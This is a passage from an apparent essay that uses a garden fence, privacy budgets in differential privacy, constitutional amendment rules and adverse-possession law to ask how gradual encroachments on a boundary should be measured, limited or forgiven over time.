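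Jefferson used a French table of deaths to work out how long a generation lasts. He imagined a society with the same number of births every year and found that half of the people aged 21 or over would be dead within 18 years and 8 months. After about 19 years, then, most of the adults who could have agreed to a law are dead. Jefferson concluded that every law and constitution expires at that point, and that enforcing one for longer is "an act of force, and not of right".

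He expected the objection that people can always repeal a law they dislike, and replied that repeal takes effort and that factions, bribery and unequal representation get in its way. He concluded that a law that ends by itself is easier to control than one that people have to repeal. An outdated anchor raises the same problem if the people who benefit from it can block every attempt to change it. The garden's owner, for instance, has little reason to vote for a correction that would take 1.5 m from her.

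Madison, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (1790), called Jefferson's idea a great one but doubted that it would work. A government revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age, and each revision would create new factions. If the government expired unless people renewed it by a certain date, a delay could leave the country without one. Some debts, such as those taken on to repel an invasion, also benefit people who aren't yet born and may take more than 19 years to repay.

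Madison's objections to letting ordinary laws expire were practical. Unless legislators renewed the laws in time, most property rights would become "absolutely defunct", and people who wanted the old rights back would fight those who wanted new ones. Property would lose value as the expiry date approached, and the uncertainty would discourage steady work and favour the shrewd.

Madison's practical objections apply well to agent boundaries, though neither man was writing about them. If the garden's anchor expired at midnight and the council met the next morning, the neighbour could move the fence 3 m overnight without breaking any rule. The owner would also be unlikely to plant a pear tree near the fence in year 17 if its protection ended in year 19. The old anchor should therefore stay in force until a new one has passed its bridge.

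Madison also argued that people tacitly consent to existing laws if they don't object, and that society can't do without this assumption. Majority rule depends on it, because in strict theory everyone must first have agreed to let the majority decide, and people born later never expressly did. But he admitted that the doctrine could be dangerous. With boundaries, the danger is that an owner may say nothing about a 2 cm move because she hasn't noticed it. It seems reasonable to treat her silence as consent to keeping the anchor she already has, but not to replacing it.

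In an 1816 letter to Samuel Kercheval, Jefferson no longer asked for automatic expiry, only that constitutions provide for their own revision every 19 or 20 years. He said he was no advocate of frequent and untried changes, but compared living under old institutions to making a man wear the coat he wore as a boy. A compulsory review is easier to reconcile with Madison's objections than automatic expiry, since the old rules can stay in force during the review. It also prevents those who benefit from an old anchor from keeping the question off the agenda, although they may still win the vote. Madison thought Jefferson's principle could be a "salutary curb" on people who would burden their successors unjustly.

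### A fixed core and a revisable margin

A rule-maker can fix a core of the boundary permanently and let people revise the rest. Germany's constitution, the *Basic Law*, works this way. Parliament can amend most of it with two-thirds majorities in both chambers, but Article 79(3) bars changes to the principles of Article 1, which makes human dignity inviolable, and Article 20, under which Germany is a democratic and social federal state governed by law.

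Article 79(3) also guarantees that the country will be divided into states with some power of their own and a basic role in making laws. It doesn't protect any particular state or its borders, and in 1952 three states in the south-west merged into what became Baden-Württemberg.

For the garden, the core might be the 15 m nearest the house, with an anchor that stays at year 0. The council could reset the anchor for the outer 5 m every five years. Even if it used simple resets, the neighbour would need 250 years to take the outer part at 2 cm a year, and he could then go only 10 cm further. For the woman with the AI assistant, the core might be her power to switch it off and a list of decisions she wants to keep for herself. She could hand other decisions to the assistant and take them back as she liked.

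Jefferson would presumably have objected to any permanent core, because it is where the dead bind the living most tightly. The best reply is to put in the core mainly what later people need to revise everything else, such as free elections and courts. Similarly, the woman can't reconsider any of her choices about the assistant if she can no longer switch it off. But the people who write a core may not choose so well. The US Constitution, for example, barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of enslaved people.

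The edge of the core can also be vague. In the garden, the council can settle it with a number, as it does with the tolerance, but there is no such number for human dignity. Suppose parliament passes a series of amendments, each letting the police listen in on private homes in slightly more cases. Everyone agrees that constant surveillance of every home would violate human dignity, but no single amendment seems to be the one that violates it. If judges compare each amendment only with the text just before it, they are using a moving anchor inside the part of the constitution that was supposed to be fixed.

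They could instead compare the combined effect of all the amendments with the 1949 text. That would catch the slow expansion of surveillance, but they would still have to decide what dignity requires. West German law in 1949 punished sex between men, and few people now would want dignity to mean only what lawyers understood by it then. A precise list of forbidden acts, such as torture, would leave less room for interpretation but would miss threats that nobody foresaw.

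A rule-maker can make mistakes at the edge of the core less harmful by placing a buffer around it. Changes in the buffer are possible but have to pass a stricter bridge test than changes in the margin. The buffer will have vague edges too, but if judges wrongly place a core change in the buffer, it still has to pass the stricter test. If the change is one of a series, judges can also compare the whole series with the original text.

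## Budgets that refill with time

When a council resets an anchor, it forgets on a single day everything the neighbour has taken. It could instead forget a little every year. A decaying budget is a limit on total encroachment in which older encroachments count for less as time passes. Let $e_t$ be the encroachment in year $t$ and $L_t$ the recorded total. The rule is

$$L_t = \gamma L_{t-1} + e_t, \qquad L_t \le B,$$

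where $B$ is the budget and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of last year's total that still counts this year. Only encroachments enter the total, so the sale and the landslip stay out of it.

### What a decaying budget permits

Let $B$ be 10 cm and $\gamma$ be 0.9, so that a tenth of the record fades each year. If the neighbour takes 2 cm a year, the recorded total is 2 cm in year 1, 3.8 cm in year 2 and 9.4 cm in year 6. In year 7 it reaches 10.4 cm and he breaks the rule, only a year later than he would under a fixed anchor.

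If he takes 1 cm a year, he never breaks it. The recorded total climbs towards 10 cm but can't pass it, because at 10 cm it would lose 1 cm a year, as much as he adds. He still takes 1 m in a century and the whole garden in 2,000 years.

For any steady encroachment $e$, the total settles where $L = \gamma L + e$, which gives $L = e/(1-\gamma)$. Keeping this within the budget requires

$$e \le (1-\gamma)B.$$

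The neighbour can gain more by taking a large amount in the first year. If he takes 10 cm that year and 1 cm in every later year, the total stays at exactly 10 cm, and after 30 years he has 39 cm.

Slower fading reduces the steady rate of loss. With $\gamma$ at 0.99 it is 1 mm a year, which an owner might not mind. But no value below 1 permanently limits the total loss, and an inspector could hardly measure a move of 1 mm. A budget never counts moves too small to measure, whereas measuring from a fixed anchor reveals them once enough have accumulated.

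### Sliding windows and lifetime caps

A sliding window counts every move from the last few years in full and ignores older ones. With a ten-year window and a limit of 10 cm, the neighbour can again average 1 cm a year. He could also take 10 cm at once, wait ten years and do it again. Unlike simple resets, the window stops him from taking 10 cm just before a survey date and another 10 cm just after it, because both moves fall within the same ten years.

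A lifetime cap is a budget with $\gamma$ at 1, so nothing fades.

| Rule, with a limit of 10 cm | First violation at 2 cm a year | Most he can take in 30 years | In 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decaying budget, $\gamma = 0.9$ | Year 7 | 39 cm | 109 cm |
| Ten-year sliding window | Year 6 | 30 cm | 100 cm |
| Lifetime cap | Year 6 | 10 cm | 10 cm |

Only the lifetime cap limits the total, but it eventually forbids trivial contact too. Suppose a rule capped how much strangers could touch a woman without asking over her lifetime. Every jostle on a train would count, and by the time she was forty, one more passenger brushing her sleeve would break the rule. Measurement errors also add up and use up a lifetime cap, but errors of 1 cm a year never exceed the decaying budget by themselves.

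### How privacy losses add up

The most detailed theory of such budgets comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about people without revealing much about any one of them. Here the boundary is around a person, and information about them leaks out. Its developers also had to decide how long a past leak should count, though they weren't writing about agent boundaries.

Suppose a hospital publishes the number of flu patients every day and adds a random error to each count. Its method $M$ has a privacy loss of at most $\varepsilon$ if, for any two databases $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's record and any set $O$ of possible results,

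$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in O].$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 1, any result is at most 2.7 times as likely with your record in the data as without it. An attacker who starts out 50 per cent sure that your record is included could become at most 73 per cent sure. With $\varepsilon$ at 16, the factor is about 9 million, and the attacker could become practically certain. A smaller $\varepsilon$ requires larger random errors.

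Losses add up, so ten counts from the same records, with a loss of 0.1 each, have a total loss of at most 1. As with the summed moves of a fence, the sum is only an upper limit, because leaks from independent random errors partly cancel out. For 10,000 releases with a loss of 0.01 each, simple addition gives a limit of 100, but a tighter theorem gives about 6.3 if the hospital accepts a one-in-a-million chance that the guarantee fails.

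Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, studied analysts who choose how much privacy loss to allow on each query after seeing the earlier answers. A *privacy filter* stops the analyst before the total loss exceeds a preset budget, while a *privacy odometer* only reports the total so far. Rogers and colleagues proved that simple addition works for both. The refined theorem can't be applied directly to the losses actually incurred, so they derived new bounds for that case. Simple addition works for the council too, because the neighbour in the garden chooses each move after seeing how the inspector reacted to the last one.

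A filter acts before each release, because the hospital can't take back a number once people have read it. A council could likewise make the neighbour apply before he moves the fence, and refuse any move that would exceed the budget.

### Protecting a stretch of time

A filter whose budget never refills is a lifetime cap. Kellaris, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2014) point out in *Differentially Private Event Sequences over Infinite Streams* that hiding a person's whole history in an endless stream requires infinite error. If the hospital divides a total loss of 1 equally among $n$ days, the random error in each day's count averages $n$ patients. Over 10,000 days, that is an average error of 10,000 patients per count, which makes the figures useless.

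Their alternative protects any series of events that fits into $w$ successive steps. If $\varepsilon_k$ is the loss at step $k$, it is enough that

$$\sum_{k=i-w+1}^{i} \varepsilon_k \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } i.$$

This is a sliding window. If $w$ is 14 days, the hospital can spread its budget over two weeks, and the average error is 14 patients a day however long it publishes. The guarantee covers a stay of up to two weeks. Somebody who attends for a year can lose up to 27 times as much privacy, because a year spans parts of 27 such windows.

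Kellaris and colleagues also designed ways to spend the budget where it is most useful. In one, the hospital uses half the budget to check whether the figures have changed since the last publication, and publishes new ones only if they have. Each publication uses half of what remains of the other half. With a window of three steps, a budget of 1 and publications at steps 1, 3 and 4, the publications use 0.25, 0.125 and 0.1875. The last share is larger than the one before it because step 1 has left the window and its share is available again.

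In the other method, the hospital may save the budget from days when it published nothing and use it on one accurate figure. It must then publish nothing for as many days as it drew from, or a window that starts with the large release could exceed the limit. A council that let the neighbour save five years of unused allowance would need to impose a similar pause after he used it.

In *Infinite Stream Estimation under Personalized w-Event Privacy* (2025), each protected user sets their own window and budget. *Personalized w-Event Privacy for Infinite Stream Estimation* (2026) reports more accurate statistics than those from methods that give everyone the same window and budget. An owner could similarly decide how long her neighbour's moves should count, ideally before he can influence her.

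### Apple's daily allowance

In 2016 Apple announced that it would use differential privacy when it collected data such as new words and emoji. Devices would scramble each item before sending it. Apple didn't publish the size of the privacy loss, so Tang, Korolova and colleagues worked it out by decompiling the software, watching it run and changing its settings (*Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, 2017).

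The loss for each item was 1 or 2, which is ordinary in academic work. But each day the settings allowed two new words at 2 each, ten links into apps at 1 each, one emoji at 1 and one search item at 1, for a total of 16. The device added another 16 every day, so the permitted total after a year was 5,840.

Part of this was theoretical in 2017 because the app links weren't yet working on Macs. The real maximum there was 6 a day, and it was 14 on the iPhone version that Tang and colleagues examined. Apple also sent no user or device identifiers with the reports. Tang and colleagues thought this might reduce the danger, but they left the question open.

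Unused allowance carried over, so somebody who typed no emoji for 20 days could type two in each of ten languages, and the device would send ten that day and ten the next. Apple's scheme was therefore looser than a strict daily limit, and it had no pause like the one Kellaris and colleagues require. It still resembles the yearly limit on the fence, because every item complied with a reasonable limit while the permitted total grew for as long as the user stayed enrolled.

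Andersson, Pagh and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Counting with Gradual Privacy Expiration*, make the same complaint about refreshed budgets in general. In the worst case, for example when an organisation reuses old data, the privacy loss is multiplied by the number of refreshes. But they do let the guarantee for each item weaken with age, at a rate fixed in advance, because a visit to a website a minute ago may be more sensitive than one last week. In one version, the permitted loss grows with the logarithm of the item's age, so it rises by roughly the same amount each time the age doubles. The error in a running count over $T$ steps then grows like $\log T$, compared with $(\log T)^2$ for the best known methods whose protection never weakens.

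A council could set a logarithmic limit on total encroachment, such as 10 cm plus 1 cm each time the anchor's age doubles after the first year. This would allow 15 cm after 32 years and 20 cm after 1,024. The limit would still grow without end, but far too slowly for a patient neighbour to exploit.

### Whose budget is it?

The garden could have ten neighbours instead of one. If each has a budget of 10 cm, the owner can lose a total of 1 m before anyone breaks the rule. If all ten share one budget, the first can use it up and leave nothing for a neighbour who needs 2 cm for a drainpipe.

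Web browsers face both problems. W3C's *Attribution Level 1* (2026), a draft standard for measuring whether advertisements lead to purchases, limits how much each browser reveals to each site. Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues explain in *Big Bird* (2025) that the browser divides a person's data into periods such as weeks, and each week's data has its own budget. A question about advertisements seen in the first week of March draws on that week's budget, no matter when an advertiser asks it. Once the budget is gone, the browser sends an empty report. Old budgets don't refill, which avoids the reuse that worried Andersson and colleagues. But because each new week brings a new budget, a habit that shows up every week can still leak a little each time.

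Tholoniat and colleagues proved that giving each advertiser a separate budget guarantees less than it appears to. If advertisers pool their results, the losses add up. Even if they don't, one advertiser's results can affect which advertisements people see next, and therefore the data another advertiser measures. The worst-case loss grows in proportion to the number of advertisers. A shared budget solves this, but a hostile company could register many websites and drain it so that nobody else can measure anything. The proposed remedy, which the draft standard has adopted, ties each site's share to actions the user really took, such as visiting a page, and limits how many sites can draw on one action.

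Because a garden has few neighbours, a council could combine the two approaches by setting one limit on the owner's total loss and reserving a small part of it for each neighbour. A shared limit is much more important for a person whom hundreds of companies are trying to influence, because she could lose most of her independence even if each company took only a little.

### When is it right to forget?

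A budget that refills with time is more useful for wrongs that leave no lasting mark, such as waking a neighbour at night, than for injuries that heal. Ten such nights amount to harassment if they fall within a month, but not if they are spread over thirty years. There is also little reason to count a bruise at full weight ten years later, but a fixed anchor already handles that case, because the measured distance falls to zero once the arm returns to its earlier state.

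The garden doesn't regain its missing 60 cm with time, so this argument doesn't support the neighbour's case. Some information stays sensitive longer than other information. Where someone had lunch last Tuesday soon stops mattering, but her genome will be as revealing in thirty years as it is now.

Another argument is that people come to rely on the new boundary. Suppose the neighbour sells his house to a family who don't know the fence was moved, and they build a bedroom on the strip. Tearing it down in year 30 would hurt people who did nothing wrong. As with Waldron's waterholes, a change in circumstances can change what justice requires, although here the person who gains may have helped cause the change.

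Evidence also gets lost over time, which is one of the usual reasons for limitation periods, the deadlines for bringing a claim to court. After thirty years, witnesses may have died and surveys may have gone missing, so an innocent neighbour may be unable to prove where his fence once stood. In England, for example, a person generally has six years to sue over a broken contract. The period generally doesn't start while the wrongdoer deliberately hides the relevant facts. This is sensible, because otherwise a wrongdoer could escape a claim by hiding the facts until the deadline passed.

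In effect, a limitation period turns a fixed anchor into one that trails the boundary by the length of the period. If the owner can complain only about the last ten years, her claim in year 30 is measured from where the fence stood in year 20. She can recover 20 cm, and the neighbour keeps the 40 cm taken before then.

### Adverse possession

Property law goes further. Under adverse possession, someone who occupies land without the owner's permission for long enough can claim ownership of the land itself. In England and Wales the period is 10 years for registered land and 12 for unregistered land, according to the law firm Devonshires. The occupation must be uninterrupted, and the occupier must intend to possess the land.

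The obvious objection is that this rewards patience. A thief who hides a painting for ten years doesn't deserve it more than one caught after a week, and a neighbour who takes 2 cm of land a year would come to own each strip ten years after taking it. The rule also favours people who can plan. A company that knows when its encroachments will stop counting can time them accordingly, and the people it affects may not know that it is doing so.

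English law partly answers this objection. When someone applies for registered land, the owner can usually defeat the claim by objecting. There is an exception for strips along a boundary, but the applicant must have reasonably believed for at least ten years that the land was his. The neighbour in the garden example knew the land wasn't his, so the exception wouldn't protect his 60 cm. It might protect the owner, though, because she honestly believed for 30 years that her fence was in the right place. If she met the other conditions, she could keep the 1.5 m that the survey assigned to her neighbour.

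The UK Supreme Court considered similar facts in *Brown (Respondent) v Ridley and another (Appellants)* (2025). The Ridleys bought a plot in 2004, and a fence and hedge that people took for the boundary enclosed part of Mr Brown's land. They used the strip as a garden and later to build a house, as Irwin Mitchell's *Supreme Court clarifies rules on boundary disputes* recounts. They applied for ownership in 2019, about 21 months after they had stopped reasonably believing the strip was theirs. The court had to decide whether the ten years of reasonable belief must run right up to the application.

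The judges decided unanimously that any ten years within the period of occupation would be enough. The stricter reading would have forced people to apply as soon as they discovered a mistake. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright notes the concern that this would lead to needless disputes, since people need time to think and take advice. But the ruling lets somebody who discovers the truth in year 11 say nothing and claim the land later. Osborne Clarke's *UK Supreme Court clarifies 10-year 'reasonable belief' requirement in adverse possession applications* (2025) advises landowners to inspect their boundaries regularly.

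That is reasonable advice for an owner who can measure the boundary, but it is of little use to the woman with the AI assistant, because she would have to inspect her judgement using the same judgement that the assistant has affected. A deadline that starts when the encroachment happens could run out before she can notice anything.

### Letting only settled entries fade

One repair is to let an entry fade only after the encroacher has restored the boundary or the owner has validly accepted the change. Let $U_t$ be the encroachments that are still unsettled, $s_t$ the amount settled in year $t$, and $R_t$ the fading record of settled ones. The rule becomes

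$$R_t = \gamma R_{t-1} + s_t, \qquad U_t + R_t \le B.$$

The neighbour who takes 1 cm a year and gives nothing back now breaks the rule in year 11, when $U_t$ reaches 11 cm, and waiting doesn't help him. Because $U_t$ can never lawfully exceed $B$, the boundary can never lawfully be more than $B$ from its anchor, once the consent ledger has adjusted that anchor for changes the owner accepted.

The rule also limits back-and-forth moves within the tolerance, which a fixed anchor alone allows. If the neighbour moves the fence 5 cm inward every spring and returns it every autumn, the total is 5 cm in year 1, 9.5 cm in year 2 and about 13.6 cm in year 3, which exceeds the limit. But if he moves the fence 6 cm once and puts it back, half of the entry fades within seven years. Unlike a lifetime cap, this gives him a reason to make repairs.

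An accepted encroachment still counts for a while because the neighbour took the land before he asked. If acceptance erased the entry at once, he would lose nothing by taking land first and offering payment only when somebody noticed. As with the consent ledger, neither silence nor agreement obtained by wearing someone down should count as acceptance.

The family with the bedroom on the strip is a harder case, because they can't restore the land cheaply and the owner may refuse to accept its loss. A court could let the bedroom stay, order the family to pay for the strip, and treat the payment as a settlement. This amounts to a forced sale, so it should be open only to people who made an honest mistake. Otherwise a rich neighbour could build first and buy the garden at the court's price.

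Lost evidence is less of a problem if the council keeps good records. It could set a deadline for disputing an entry's accuracy, while witnesses are still available, and keep undisputed entries at full weight until somebody settles them.

Some encroachments can't be undone. A hospital can't make people forget a diagnosis, so for privacy the repair mostly becomes a lifetime cap again, and releasing statistics forever would again require infinite error. When information goes stale, it seems better to let the entry fade at about the rate the information stops mattering. For a genome that rate is close to zero, so whoever collects it should have to stop when the budget runs out.
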